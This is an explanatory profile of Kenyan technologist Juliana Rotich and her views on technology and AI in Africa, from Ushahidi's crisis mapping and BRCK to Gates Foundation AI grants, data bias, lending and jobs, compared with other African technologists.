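# Juliana Rotich on the opportunities and risks of AI for Africa

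## Crisis mapping, internet access and jobs: her arguments from 2007 to 2019

Juliana Rotich (born 1977) is a Kenyan technologist and entrepreneur. She co-founded Ushahidi, a non-profit whose software collects and maps reports from the public, and BRCK, a company that makes equipment for getting online where power and networks are unreliable. She later worked at Safaricom, Kenya's largest mobile operator, on mobile money, which lets people pay and save by phone without a bank account. She also joined a committee that advises the Gates Foundation on AI ethics.

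Her known public remarks on AI are few and short. CIO Africa quoted one, a post about joining that committee, in *Juliana Rotich Gets Role In Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation*. Up to 2019 she spoke almost entirely about technology in general, especially about people whose information never reaches anyone who could use it. That problem is older than AI, but machine learning makes its consequences worse.

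Machine learning means building a computer system by having it find patterns in examples, called training data, instead of writing out its rules by hand. A speech recogniser learns from recordings paired with written transcripts. Its developers run it over the recordings many times, and after each pass a procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers to bring its output closer to the transcripts. If nearly all the recordings are in English, the adjustments fit English, and a speaker of another language gets garbled text. Researchers use the word "bias" for errors that fall systematically on some groups or places, often because the training data represent them badly. An overall score can hide bias. If one test recording in a hundred is in Swahili, a system that fails on all the Swahili recordings and gets the rest right still scores 99%. Innovators Under 35's *Kathleen Siminyu* (2022), a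 profile of a researcher at the Mozilla Foundation, described voice search and machine translation as unavailable in languages that millions of Africans speak. Siminyu addressed this by supplying the missing examples through a fellowship whose members created nine open data sets in African languages.

Rotich's background was in networks and databases. She chaired her school's computer club in Nairobi and moved to the United States at 18. She studied computer science at the University of Missouri, set up routers for the telecoms company Sprint and then worked as a coder and project manager in Chicago. In 2007 a fellowship took her to a TED conference in Tanzania, where, according to TechCentral's *Meet Juliana Rotich, Kenyan tech crusader* (2013), she met Erik Hersman and Ory Okolloh. The three founded Ushahidi with the programmer David Kobia the next year.

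### How a report reached the map

Kenya's disputed presidential election of December 2007 set off riots that killed more than 1,300 people, according to Pelz's *Kenyan Juliana Rotich receives German Africa Prize* (2019). The government banned live news coverage on 30 December. According to Facing History and Ourselves' *Open-Source Participation*, Okolloh, who was blogging about the crisis, asked her readers on 3 January 2008 whether any "techies" would map the violence using Google Maps, and the Ushahidi site opened six days later. The name is Swahili for "testimony".

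The method was crowdsourcing, which means collecting information from many people who each send in a small part of it. Okolloh later described how the platform handled text messages. A witness sends a message to a local phone number. FrontlineSMS, a program for handling text messages in bulk, passes it to the Ushahidi platform, which also takes in reports by email and through the website. The message then appears on the site, and an administrator can decide whether to reply.

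Checking reports is the hard step, and the software does not automate it. In Kenya the team compared witnesses' reports with information from journalists, aid organisations and government sources. An administrator can also publish a report without verifying it, and the list of reports then marks it as unverified so that readers can judge for themselves. The reason, given in an interview in the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), is that when someone may be lying under a collapsed building, there is no time to send a team to confirm it first. Publishing unverified reports is sensible after an earthquake, but during ethnic violence a false report can itself do harm.

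Checking reports is even harder when there are many of them. After the attacks in Mumbai in November 2008, members of Ushahidi's developer community began work on Swift River, a program for sorting the many messages that arrive in the first hours of a crisis. It picked out the people, places and organisations named in incoming text, and used algorithms to estimate how far to trust each source. According to Strange Attractor's *Ushahidi*, a live blog of a talk by Rotich, she explained that either a crowd or algorithms could do the filtering. This is the closest she is known to have come to discussing AI in those years, and the wording is the blogger's paraphrase. Ushahidi stopped developing Swift River in December 2014.

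In *Ushahidi* (2017), an interview in the journal Field Actions Science Reports, Rotich said that 450,000 people used the first Kenyan site in 2007 and 2008. That figure is almost certainly an error by a factor of ten. *About Ushahidi* (2010), the organisation's own account, gives 45,000 users in Kenya, and the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Killer SMS, Incitement and the Kenyan Elections* gives "more than 45,000 Kenyans".

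Rotich said the software later spread to 160 countries, with 90,000 deployments and 6.5 million posts. A deployment is one copy of the platform that somebody has set up. Most were for testing, training or curiosity, so the total is a poor measure of how many crises people mapped. She also said that Ushahidi could not count its users because the platform had no login. The human rights organisation Rights CoLab has since given larger totals of 150,000 maps and 50 million posts.

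Rotich named five reasons for the spread:

- The software was simple to use, though only after some work. Early versions needed technical skill and a server; a hosted version cut the time to set up a new map from 30 minutes to 3.
- It worked where connections were weak.
- It ran on many devices, down to a basic mobile phone.
- Organisations verified the testimonies, each by its own strategy, with toolkits from Ushahidi to guide them.
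- The finances mixed grants, mainly from foundations and digital companies, with paid custom work for clients.

Ushahidi also published the platform as open-source software, which anyone may read, use and change. Groups in Haiti, Japan and Syria could therefore adapt it instead of building their own.

### The same phones carried the hate messages

Rotich had reservations about technology as well as enthusiasm for it. In September 2008 Harvard's Berkman Center published her case study, written with Joshua Goldstein, of Kenya's election crisis. According to the abstract of Goldstein's *Mobile Phones, the Internet and Kenya's 2007-08 Presidential Election Crisis* (2008), phones and the internet were a catalyst for ethnic mob violence as well as for citizen journalism and human rights campaigns.

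iRevolutions' *ISA 2009 Digital Technologies in Kenya's Post Election Crisis* (2009) summarises the evidence, which is mostly about text messages. They were cheap and quick to pass on, and some called for killing. One asked people to list everyone they knew from the Luo, one of Kenya's main ethnic groups. Officials considered shutting down the text system, but Safaricom's chief executive, Michael Joseph, talked them out of it, and the company instead sent messages of peace to all nine million of its customers. A Kenyan web forum, Mashahada, closed when hostile posts swamped it. Days later its administrator, Kobia, opened "I Have No Tribe", a site for constructive discussion.

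This gave Goldstein and Rotich hope that moderate voices could reply by text, which they cannot do by radio. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect was less hopeful, reporting that murderous messages overwhelmed an operator's appeal for peace. Neither source measures how the peace messages affected violence, so the disagreement remains unresolved. The case study also reported that companies and governments could trace senders fairly easily, and that the government received contact details for more than 1,700 people who had allegedly promoted mob violence.

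### BRCK and the unreliable network

Rotich told TechCentral in May 2013, "We wanted to change how information flows in the world," and added that without a connection it would not flow at all. She had moved back to Kenya from Chicago in 2011 and found that the internet went down with every power cut. A month after the interview, she presented BRCK, her team's response to this problem, at the TEDGlobal conference in *Meet BRCK, Internet access built for Africa* (2013).

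Rotich argued that engineers had designed ordinary modems for places with constant electricity and internet. The BRCK was a modem for places where both were unreliable. When the power failed, it switched to the nearest mobile phone network and ran on its battery for eight hours. It was to hold several SIM cards, with software that would switch to the fastest network. In rural areas it could serve as the main connection. Local finance did not support hardware projects, so the team raised money from the public on Kickstarter. Rotich also complained that a call from Kenya to Rwanda, Ghana or Nigeria cost six times as much as one to the United States or China.

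The device helped people who were already online but had unreliable connections. Most people in Sub-Saharan Africa were still offline, and GSMA, the mobile industry's association, put mobile internet subscribers there at 17% of the population in 2013. BRCK's later work addressed this lack of access more directly. Rotich said in *Technology can boost efficiency*, an interview with the German-African business association Afrika-Verein, that by 2019 the company was making education kits for schools in hard-to-reach areas and had become the largest provider of public Wi-Fi in Sub-Saharan Africa.

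The team joked that "If it works in Africa, it'll work anywhere." Rotich repeatedly made the argument behind the joke, in 2013 about modems, in 2017 about software for places with little bandwidth, and in 2019 about language. By then, Ushahidi was available in 38 languages. That success does not carry over directly to AI, because translating a program's menus takes far less work than gathering enough recordings or text to train a machine-learning system in a language.

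### Reports need someone to act on them

Another of her themes was the direction in which information flows. In 2013 she spoke of "collective intelligence", the fuller picture that emerges when citizens each share what they can see. In 2017 she urged governments to use crowdsourcing for a "bottom up flow of information" to help them put resources where people needed them. In 2019 she said that decisions a decade earlier had often left out people on the ground because information flowed from the top down.

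Her best example was Nigeria, where civic groups ran a site called Reclaim Naija. Voters could report that a polling station had opened late or that there was a problem with the materials, and the authorities could then step in. But Rotich told Afrika-Verein that elections also need institutions and organisations that use the technology and make people feel the process responds to them. She said the same of economic development: "technology alone is not the key to making progress."

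Ushahidi's own practice had moved that way. For Kenya's 2013 election it trained more than 200 volunteers and, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, arranged for state institutions and the police to respond to emergency reports. In the 2017 interview, Rotich praised Voice of Kibera, through which residents of a marginalised Nairobi settlement report local problems, as proof that technology can help citizens regain decision-making power, but she gave no example of an authority changing a decision because of it.

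### The UN group on people missing from the data

In 2014 and 2015 Rotich sat on the Independent Expert Advisory Group (IEAG), a panel of more than 20 experts that UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon had asked for advice on a "data revolution". *'A World That Counts' Presented to Secretary-General*, a statement by the group and not by Rotich herself, names two problems, invisibility and inequality.

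Invisibility meant that people went uncounted. Most data sets left out indigenous populations and slum dwellers, and nearly 230 million children under five had no record of their birth. Averages hid other people. Many household surveys produced a single national figure for access to safe water in rural areas, so they could not show a district where the wells had failed. The group therefore asked for figures broken down by place, wealth, sex, age and disability, under the principle that "no one should be invisible".

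Inequality meant unequal access to data and unequal ability to use them. A mobile broadband subscription cost more than 10% of average monthly income per head in Nicaragua, Bolivia and Honduras, compared with less than 0.1% in France. African countries spent about 1.1% of GDP on internet services, less than a third of the share in richer countries. The IEAG warned that such gaps would widen without deliberate action. It recommended new funding for statistics in poorer countries and common standards on privacy and quality.

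The group also recognised that collecting data about people can put them at risk. It wanted data on ethnicity where relevant, but with protection for privacy and human rights, and it listed data sovereignty (a country's or community's control over how data about it are stored, used and sold) among the things to safeguard. These conditions matter because such information can be misused, as in Kenya in 2008, when people sent text messages asking for lists of Luo names. The conditions apply equally to training data, because adding people to a data set can reduce a system's errors about them but also gives whoever holds the data more power over them.

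### Small businesses and the shortage of jobs

By 2019 Rotich was talking more about the economy. She had run the East African business of the German chemical company BASF until the end of 2018 and was working on her fourth start-up, a platform for small and medium-sized firms. She told Afrika-Verein that such firms are the engine of most economies, and that Kenya and other African countries could learn from Germany's reliance on them. She saw technology's role as making things more efficient. She did not say whether more efficient small firms would also hire more people, which is the main question for her next subject.

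On 23 October 2019 Rotich received the German Africa Prize in Berlin from Chancellor Angela Merkel. According to Pelz, Rotich said in her speech that more and more young people were entering labour markets, "but we are not creating new jobs and founding new companies fast enough".

Her warning was about population growth rather than AI. She worried that the number of people looking for work was rising faster than the number of jobs, which would be true even if no machine ever replaced a worker. In the remarks that Pelz quoted, she did not raise the separate worry that automation would eliminate existing jobs.

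Rotich's remedy was more companies, and one obstacle was a lack of money. In *Speech by Federal Chancellor Angela Merkel* (2019), Merkel recalled young founders in Ghana telling her how hard it was to find investors. The BRCK team had run into similar difficulty in Kenya six years earlier. Rotich planned to pitch her own platform to investors on the same trip to Berlin. *Black Heroes of the Internet* (Nash, 2020) describes her as head of strategic partnerships at Boya, a financial technology firm she had co-founded in Nairobi.

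## Her roles and statements on AI in farming, finance and health, 2019 to 2026

Rotich's longest known statement about AI is four sentences in an August 2023 Gates Foundation press release about grants for AI projects in poorer countries. She argued that new technology often brings uneven benefits because of existing discrimination, inequality and bias, and that AI is "no different". She said developers in richer countries make most AI tools, and the data they use from poorer regions "is often incomplete or inaccurate". She wanted these developers to build AI responsibly and with its users' needs in mind, and said solutions "can be transformative when they are locally inspired".

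Some of the wording may have come from the foundation's staff. Its chief executive, Mark Suzman, had already written in *The first principles guiding our work with AI* of "uneven benefits in many parts of the world" from earlier technologies. But Suzman thought the main cause was lack of access to innovation, whereas Rotich blamed discrimination. Cheaper copies of existing tools should solve most of the problem if the cause is lack of access, but they will spread errors if the tools work badly for some people.

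Incomplete data and inaccurate data also need different fixes. Suppose a developer trains a system to spot risky pregnancies from clinic records. If the records leave out women who gave birth at home, adding those women would help. But if busy nurses guessed the blood pressures they wrote down, adding more such records would only train the system to match the guesses more closely. Rotich mentioned both problems but did not say which she thought was more common.

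### What she said in Dakar

On 10 October 2023 Rotich joined a panel in Dakar at the annual meeting of Grand Challenges, the Gates Foundation's programme of open calls for research proposals. Grand Challenges' *AI for the World* (2023) lists the other speakers as Bill Gates, Rwanda's health minister Sabin Nsanzimana, Sierra Leone's chief minister David Sengeh and the South African researcher Rachel Adams.

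In remarks quoted by allAfrica, Rotich said AI was at its beginning, which was good because "we can decide the intent". For health, farming and other uses, she asked, "what is the intent we are driving and the outcomes we seek?" She wanted young Africans to have the tools to become AI developers, and called on companies, governments and philanthropists to create the conditions for AI to work as intended.

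Intent alone is a weak safeguard. Nobody designed Kenya's text-message network to spread calls for killing, but her own case study of the 2007–08 crisis described people using it for that. Her call for better conditions around the technology partly answers this objection, although she doesn't specify in the quoted remarks which laws or institutions she had in mind.

She also said that companies could take up Grand Challenges projects, and that Africa, like richer countries, had something to gain: "we also have commercial interests in Africa too". Africans needed to work out what those interests were, she said, because they were tied to social ones. Adams was more wary of developers whose main motives were competition and profit. Rotich's claim that commercial and social interests go together is plausible for some products and false for others. Lending, discussed below, offers examples of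 both.

These are her last known public remarks on AI. In them, she did not return to her 2019 warning about jobs, and she is not known to have said whether AI will create or destroy work in Africa.

The Platform Cooperativism Consortium, which promotes online platforms that their workers or users own, announced a talk by Rotich for Digital Africa Rising, a conference in Mombasa in November 2024. The planned subjects were links between African countries, local solutions, translation as a way of reaching more people, and creative networks, but not AI, although it was a theme of the event. In the programme, Co-operative University of Kenya's *The Second Co-operative Movement Stakeholders' Annual Conference 2024* (2024), the organisers pointed to AI's fast-rising influence and asked what the digital era meant for co-operatives. Co-op News' *Can co-ops address AI labour inequities in East Africa?*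 covered a debate at the conference about workers who label training data, but did not quote Rotich.

She was also due to lecture at Princeton on 20 November 2025. The university's Africa World Initiative announced the lecture in *Juliana Rotich, Information Technologist and Entrepreneur, Kenya* (2025), which gives her biography but not the topic. No transcript of either talk is known.

### Atlas AI and estimates from satellite images

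Rotich's link to AI in farming is a seat on the board of Atlas AI, a company that estimates crop yields and living standards in places with little data. CIO Africa reported the seat in 2023, and two undated biographies, Doha Forum's *Juliana Rotich* and 4GAMECHANGERS's *Juliana Rotich*, also list it. She has made no known public comment on the company's work, and the seat is not evidence of what she thinks of it.

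Three Stanford professors, David Lobell, Marshall Burke and Stefano Ermon, founded Atlas AI in 2018 with the Rockefeller Foundation, an American philanthropy. They wanted to get around the cost of surveys. According to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Atlas AI appoints Victoria Coleman as CEO* (2019), a census or household survey takes a long time and costs a great deal, particularly in poor countries and those in conflict. A satellite passes over every village whether or not a survey team can reach it. The general method works like this:

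1. Field teams visit a sample of places. They record what households own or spend, or how much farmers harvest, and note the location. Researchers call these measurements "ground truth".
2. Developers pair each measurement with satellite images of the same place.
3. A machine-learning system finds features of the images that go with higher or lower measurements, such as roofing, roads or the greenness of fields.
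4. Developers test the system on surveyed places that they kept out of the training data.
5. If the results are good enough, they run it on images of places that nobody has surveyed.

For crops, the images also record near-infrared light, which people can't see. Healthy leaves reflect a lot of it and absorb red light. A common index of plant health divides the difference between the near-infrared and red reflections by their sum. A field that reflects 50% of near-infrared light and 10% of red light scores (0.5 − 0.1) ÷ (0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.67. A thin crop that reflects 30% and 20% scores 0.2. Measured harvests then show how many tonnes per hectare tend to go with each score. Yields on small farms are harder to estimate because one pixel can cover parts of several plots with different crops.

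Wealth is less directly visible in satellite images. Atlas AI traces its approach to 2016, when its founders showed that machine learning could use these images to estimate economic well-being where survey data were missing. Good overall accuracy can hide bias here too, and the estimates are most likely to be wrong for the poorest villages.

An invented example shows why. Villages in a region spend an average of $5 per person a day, and a standard linear model using satellite images explains 70% of the variation between them. Because the images do not capture everything that makes a village rich or poor, the model's estimates are typically only 70% as far from the average as the true figures. Villages that really spend $2 are $3 below the average, so their estimates centre on 5 − (0.7 × 3), or $2.90. A programme for villages with estimates below $2.50 would miss most of them. Rich villages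 would look poorer than they are.

The Rockefeller Foundation reported in 2019 that Atlas AI checks its models against high-quality data that international partners collect in the field. These checks are useful, but they cover only places where someone has collected data. If survey teams avoid the most remote or dangerous districts, nobody can measure the model's errors there. Atlas AI promises to tell customers how each model performs and where it applies, but its public description of itself includes no error rates. It also promises "deterministic methods" for decisions that affect lives. These methods always give the same answer for the same input, which makes mistakes easier to trace but doesn't make them less likely.

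The company has moved some way from its original purpose. It launched to measure poverty, crop yields and economic trends across Sub-Saharan Africa, and to let the public browse economic data on an open platform. In August 2022 the Rockefeller Foundation (2022) announced a three-year, $5.5 million project in which Atlas AI and e-GUIDE, a group of American universities that forecasts electricity demand, would combine data on farming, power and transport in Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Uganda. The aim was to help policymakers decide where to build first. A road is worth more to a farming district that also has electricity for cold storage, which is hard to see when each sector is mapped separately. Atlas AI now describes its business as forecasting for "the physical economy" in more than 190 countries, and its website lists energy, connectivity, supply chains and health as its four areas of impact.

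Farming is no longer on that list. This matters because a telecoms company looking for its next customers needs a different map from a ministry looking for hungry districts, even if both maps start from the same images. Ownership also matters, because an African government that came to depend on Atlas AI's forecasts would face what critics call foreign dependence, meaning reliance on computing, models or platforms that organisations outside Africa own and govern. The Rockefeller Foundation described Atlas AI as a Silicon Valley start-up, although a research centre in Kigali was a partner in the 2022 project.

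### M-Pesa and the borrower without a record

Rotich's main job in 2023 was in payments. The Doha Forum describes her as Safaricom's head of fintech solutions, leading work to connect important partners to M-Pesa, the company's mobile money service. These connections let partners' computer systems exchange messages with M-Pesa automatically. For instance, when a parent pays school fees by phone, M-Pesa can notify the school's accounting software, so nobody has to match payments to pupils by hand.

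Sources disagree about her role at Safaricom. CIO Africa and Grand Challenges described her as running fintech integration in 2023. Platform Cooperativism Consortium's *Juliana Rotich* places her on an advisory board for fintech integration, and the Princeton notice calls her a former member of Safaricom's board of directors. The Princeton description is most likely a mix-up with another seat, since CIO Africa listed her on the board of a separate company, Safaricom Money Transfer Service Limited.

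Her current post is uncertain. World Economic Forum's *Juliana Rotich* still gives her Safaricom title, but the biography below it is out of date. It describes her as working on a secret start-up and sitting on the board of the Standard media group. Sakwa K (2023) reports in *Safaricom's Juliana Rotich Joins Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation Board* that she left the Standard board on 18 September 2023.

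None of these accounts mentions AI in her M-Pesa work, and she has no known statement about AI in the service's loans or fraud checks. On Kenyan lending more generally, the technology commentator Moses Kemibaro argued in *The Future Of Lending In Kenya & Africa* (2026) that access to credit is an information problem as well as a money problem. A lender may be able and willing to lend, but the customer's financial history is incomplete, scattered across institutions or invisible to the formal system. AI can help by using other records, such as phone payments, to estimate how likely someone is to repay. *Artificial Intelligence in Kenya* (2022), by the African digital rights organisation Paradigm Initiative, credited AI with giving people without bank accounts fast short-term loans. It also linked AI systems in Kenya to human rights harms and the exclusion of marginalised people.

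The same records can lead to both results. A lender that offers 1,000 shillings for a fee of 100 loses ten times as much on each default as it earns on each repayment, so it breaks even only if about 91% of borrowers repay. Market traders who deal mostly in cash might repay 95% of the time, but they have little data on their phones, and a model trained on few people like them might estimate 85%. The lender would then turn them down. It would get no repayment data from them to correct the estimate, so the mistake could last for years.

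In this case Rotich's claim about commercial and social interests holds. The lender could earn 4,500 shillings on every hundred traders, and the traders would get credit. The lender would have to discover this by lending to some people it would refuse under its model. But if the traders' true repayment rate were 85%, lending to them at that fee would lose money, and better data would only confirm that the lender should refuse them on commercial grounds. Somebody would then have to subsidise the loans, raise the fee or accept that the traders would go without this credit.

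### The Gates Foundation's committee and its first grants

Rotich's work on AI and health came through the Gates Foundation. She had already advised on AI in government. CIO Africa lists her as a past member of a task force on blockchain, AI and emerging technology at Kenya's ICT ministry, and the Doha Forum says she was appointed to a ministerial task force in 2018.

The foundation created an internal AI task force in March 2023, then recruited outside experts to advise it. The name of this advisory group varies between sources. Suzman wrote of an "ethics and equity advisory committee". Zameer Brey, who was leading the foundation's work on spreading new technology in global health, mentioned an external advisory board in an interview with Beasley (2023), *Gates Foundation's global health tech chief on the future of AI use*. The August press release said Rotich had agreed to serve on an "AI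 Ethics and Safety Advisory committee", but when she announced the appointment on LinkedIn in September, she called it the "AI and Ethics Board". Sakwa K and CIO Africa quoted her post in slightly different words, but in both versions she said only that she was honoured and looked forward to working with experts from around the world.

The name "board" has caused confusion. Sakwa K's headline put Rotich on the foundation's board, a separate body with authority over the whole organisation, whereas the committee only advises. Suzman wanted its members to share insights on programme design and ethical practice, warn about bias and unintended consequences, and "provide accountability" within the foundation and among the groups it funds. He did not say they could stop a grant. The committee has no known publications, so outsiders cannot tell what it has recommended or whether the foundation has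 followed its advice.

It is also unclear whether Rotich is still on the committee. The Doha Forum biography lists her as a member, but the almost identical 4GAMECHANGERS biography leaves the committee out. Both biographies are undated, so we can't tell which is newer. The 2025 Princeton notice also omits the committee.

Suzman also set out six principles for the foundation's own use of AI: keep to its core values, design projects with people in low-income countries, proceed responsibly, protect privacy and security, build for equitable access, and be transparent. Proceeding responsibly means starting with a few uses and expanding as evidence accumulates. Protecting privacy means obtaining informed consent, offering a way to opt out and providing materials in local languages before collecting sensitive data. Equitable access covers who owns and maintains a system as well as who receives it.

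Two of the principles can conflict. Suzman wanted data shared as widely as possible as a public good, for transparency. But a pregnancy record from a small village can identify a woman even without her name, if only one woman of her age gave birth there that month. Suzman did not explain who should decide then. Data sovereignty would give the decision to the country or community concerned, but the foundation's principles do not promise that.

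The first large test was a round of grants for large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce and analyse language. The Gates Foundation took proposals from May to 5 June 2023. It received more than 1,300, over 80% of them from low- and middle-income countries, and raised its budget from $3 million to $5 million. It选 48 projects, about one proposal in 27, and each could receive up to $100,000 (GeekWire, *Gates Foundation selects 48 projects for AI Grand Challenge grants*). The winners came from 17 countries, ten of them African: Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Mali, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Tanzania and Uganda (Gates Foundation, 2023).

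The projects went well beyond medicine. A team in India planned to help health workers manage high-risk pregnancies. Others planned to tailor advice to individual farmers in Uganda, coach teachers in Mali, and give financial advice to rural women in Nigeria, who would ask their questions aloud. These were proposals and had no results yet, but The Guardian Nigeria's *Gates Foundation picks Nigerian, 49 other global health, devt projects* wrongly reported that some of the tools had already proved beneficial to Nigerian women.

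In the Nigerian project, errors can add up because a speech recogniser has to turn the woman's question into text before a language model can answer it. If the recogniser gets nine in ten questions right, and the model gives good advice on nine in ten of those, only 81% of the women get good advice. If the recogniser did badly in her language, the figure would be much lower, however good the language model was.

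Brey told Beasley that applicants had to show they had thought about safety, ethics, privacy and existing bias, and that the grants were meant to produce evidence about what works. The foundation announced the winners in August and wanted findings in Dakar in October, which was enough time to learn whether a prototype runs but too little to learn whether it reduces deaths in childbirth. The foundation also brought in a South African think tank to help grantees assess benefits and risks, including those related to gender, according to Research ICT Africa's *RIA to collaborate with Gates Foundation to strengthen AI research*. On the day of the Dakar panel, the foundation announced another $30 million for a platform to give African scientists technical and operational support with AI.

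Three years later, the foundation's Africa chief, Dr. Basinga, warned against relying too heavily on AI. Basinga said that technology should help people tackle problems without becoming the automatic answer to every one of them (Capital FM, *Gates Foundation Africa chief Dr. Basinga urges Africa to prioritise practical AI*, 20 November 2026).

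## How her views compare with those of other African technologists, 2023 to 2026

Basinga worried about too much AI. Other African technologists have worried more about who supplies the data, who gets left out, who loses work and who owns the computers. They have discussed AI at far greater length than Rotich, so some comparisons rely on her older remarks about technology in general.

### Whose data train the systems

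Rotich said in August 2023 that the data AI developers use from poorer regions "is often incomplete or inaccurate". Angela Oduor Lungati, a software developer by training who now leads Ushahidi, sees the same gaps. In an opinion piece for the news site Context, Lungati wrote that 75 of Africa's roughly 2,000 languages have more than a million speakers each, yet the most widely used language models do not reflect this variety. She added that a non-profit with good local data may be unable to afford the computing to build its own model, or the fees for using someone else's at scale.

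But filling the gaps also carries risks. In *Angela Oduor Lungati on rethinking openness in the age of AI*, Lungati argued that data now train the systems that make decisions, as well as informing decisions. A community that supplies more data might get fairer systems, but it might also help a company build a product that the community can't afford or influence. She calls this the "paradox of inclusion".

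According to the Oxford podcast interview *Data-centred technology and building AI for humanity* (Lungati and Green, 2026), about 200,000 copies of the Ushahidi platform exist, and whoever sets one up owns the data it collects. Lungati wants to combine these collections in a "data commons", a shared pool that could improve AI systems and reveal patterns across countries.

This partly extends Ushahidi's original idea that decision-makers should hear from the people closest to a problem, who understand it best. A planned product, Distant Voices, would let people phone in or leave a WhatsApp voice note, and AI would translate, locate and classify what they said. Ushahidi has already used AI for such sorting, working with the company Dataminr to analyse millions of tweets during Kenya's 2024 protests against a finance bill.

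A reader of the 2008 map could see a single report, where it came from and whether anyone had verified it. Once a machine-learning system has trained on thousands of reports, they remain mainly as small adjustments to its internal numbers, so a user cannot tell whether an answer rests on an unverified rumour, and a witness cannot easily take a report back. Lungati has moved away from the assumption that shared information will benefit everyone who shares it. She is still inclined to open the data, but with safeguards and with some of the value returning to the people who supplied it.

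One difficulty is that an organisation usually owns the map, not the person who sent the text message. A charity could therefore agree to release reports whose senders never imagined a company might train a model on them.

Researchers who collect African language data face a similar problem. A panel at the 2025 Internet Governance Forum, summarised in Digital Watch's *WS #323 New Data Governance Models for African Nlp Ecosystems*, discussed CC0, a legal tool that lets the makers of a data set give up their copyright so anyone can use it without payment or credit, including trillion-dollar companies as well as small African start-ups. One panellist, Melissa Omino, argued that communities should own such data instead of merely consenting to its collection, and presented an alternative licence.

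The best reply to Lungati comes from her own 2026 workshop in Oxford. The participants, who covered the viewpoints of local communities, funders, data holders, AI developers and lawyers, compared five ways of governing shared data. She had expected most of them to favour community control, but they reached little agreement and leaned towards choosing someone they trusted to hold the data for them. One workshop in Oxford is weak evidence of what people in a Kenyan village would choose. But the participants' doubts about enforcement are serious, because outsiders can rarely tell whether a company has trained a model on data that a licence barred it from using.

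Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist, emphasises the power of large companies more than Rotich does. According to iAfrikan's *The Fight For AI* (2024), a notice for a podcast interview, she sees promise in AI for indigenous languages but criticises Big Tech's dominance and warns of biased data sets and growing inequality. Rotich asked developers in richer countries to build AI responsibly. If Birhane is right, that is not enough, because the same few companies would still decide what to build and for whom.

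*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers and practitioners from Africa, describes a case that supports both women's views. In 2020, Meta's moderation software was wrong 77% of the time when it flagged posts in the Middle East and North Africa. During the Tigray war in Ethiopia, Meta's moderation failed to flag hate speech. Better training data in local languages would probably reduce both kinds of error, but only Meta could decide to use it.

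In the companies' defence, they can do things that few African organisations could pay for. Manyika (2025) reports in *Turning AI's Opportunity into Reality for Africa* that Google added 110 languages, including Wolof, Fon and Luo, to its translation service in about a year. However, adding a language does not guarantee good results. Lungati noted that chatbots now speak Swahili but doubted that they could handle Luo, her family's language, really well.

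### People offline and benefits missed

In her 2013 TED talk on internet access, Rotich said that the scientific, industrial and digital revolutions "have not been evenly distributed across continents and nations". She made a similar point about AI in August 2023.

Kate Kallot focuses on infrastructure. She worked for the chip companies Intel, Arm and Nvidia before founding Amini, which builds data and computing infrastructure for poorer countries. In a July 2025 keynote, transcribed in Digital Watch's *AI in Africa* (2025), she said the United States and China had 90% of the world's data-centre capacity and 21.6% of its people, while Africa had less than 1% of the capacity and 19% of the people. By those figures, the two countries have about 80 times as much capacity per person as Africa.

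Her population shares are right, but she gave no source for the capacity figures, and 90% looks too high for data centres in general. The International Energy Agency estimated that the two countries used about 70% of the electricity that data centres consumed in 2024, though electricity use is only a rough guide to capacity. Even if their share of capacity were 70% and Africa's were 1%, they would have about 60 times as much capacity per person as Africa, so her argument would still hold.

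Kallot also said that "close to half" of humanity, or 2.6 billion people, was offline, but 2.6 billion is about a third of the world's population. In October 2025 she said that nearly a billion Africans were offline (Ma, 2025, *AI and tech are potentially the biggest equalizers Africa has ever seen*), which would be a much higher share, around two-thirds of the continent's population.

She concludes that people who are offline are "invisible" to AI systems that learn from the internet. This is largely true of language models, because people who are offline write nothing for the models to learn from. It is less true of other systems, such as Atlas AI's, whose satellite-based estimates cover villagers whether or not they have phones. But those villagers have no say in the estimates, and getting online would not be enough to give them one.

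James Manyika, the Zimbabwean-born Google senior vice president who wrote the company's Africa post, approaches exclusion differently. He accepts that AI can fail or be misused, but he considers "the most profound risk" to be "missed use", the loss of benefits that AI could have brought. His examples include flood forecasts that cover 41 African countries and research in Zambia on diagnosing tuberculosis.

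Google stands to gain from this argument. Manyika recommends broadband, cloud data centres and AI training, and the same post lists Google's undersea cables, its new cloud region in South Africa and its training programmes. He may still be right, because a family that gets no flood warning can lose everything. But an unused tool is a loss only if it works locally and nothing else would have done more good for the same money. Basinga's warning, reported by Capital FM, is a fair reply. Rotich is not known to have said whether missed uses or harmful ones worry her more.

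Manyika and Kallot both use the figure of $2.9 trillion for AI's contribution to Africa's economy by about 2030. Manyika, citing GSMA, wrote that AI "could add up to" that much, while Kallot, according to Ma, predicted that it will. That is about what the whole continent now produces in a year, and neither Manyika nor Ma explains whether it is an annual gain or a total over several years. It's better to treat the figure as an optimistic upper limit than as a forecast.

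### Jobs

Rotich's nearest statement on jobs, her October 2019 warning that too few were being created for young people, was about population, not AI.

Segun and colleagues cite a World Economic Forum forecast that India and Sub-Saharan Africa will supply about two-thirds of new workers in the coming years, and add that entry-level jobs are the most exposed to AI. If both points hold, more young Africans will be looking for their first jobs as those jobs become scarcer.

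Call centres and other outsourced office work are an obvious place for this to happen. Kenya, Ghana and other English-speaking countries have courted foreign companies with cheaper labour. Suppose that answering a customer's call costs $5 in London, $1 in Nairobi and 20 cents with a chatbot. The chatbot undercuts both cities, so Nairobi's advantage over London no longer matters. Segun and colleagues point to Zigi, a chatbot that the African telecoms company MTN uses to answer customers' queries. They say it has affected the number of call-centre staff but do not say by how much.

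Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, said "the reality is jobs will be lost" in an August 2026 interview reported in allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). He also said that 92 million jobs could disappear by 2030 and 170 million could appear, a net gain of 78 million. These are global figures, as Kenya has fewer than 60 million people. They match a World Economic Forum forecast that also counts the effects of ageing populations, the move to clean energy and other changes besides AI. Even if the forecast is right, Kenya could lose jobs overall if most of the new ones appear elsewhere. Thigo's remarks are evidence of what the government expects, not of how many jobs AI has already taken.

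His remedy resembles Rotich's call for more companies. According to another allAfrica report on the interview, he wants Kenyans to turn their skills into products and services that earn money. Kallot wants this too, and complains that trained developers from Kenya to the Philippines get stuck labelling data for other people's systems. Her counterexample is Clinton, a Nairobi data scientist who built three start-ups before he graduated and now heads data science at Amini.

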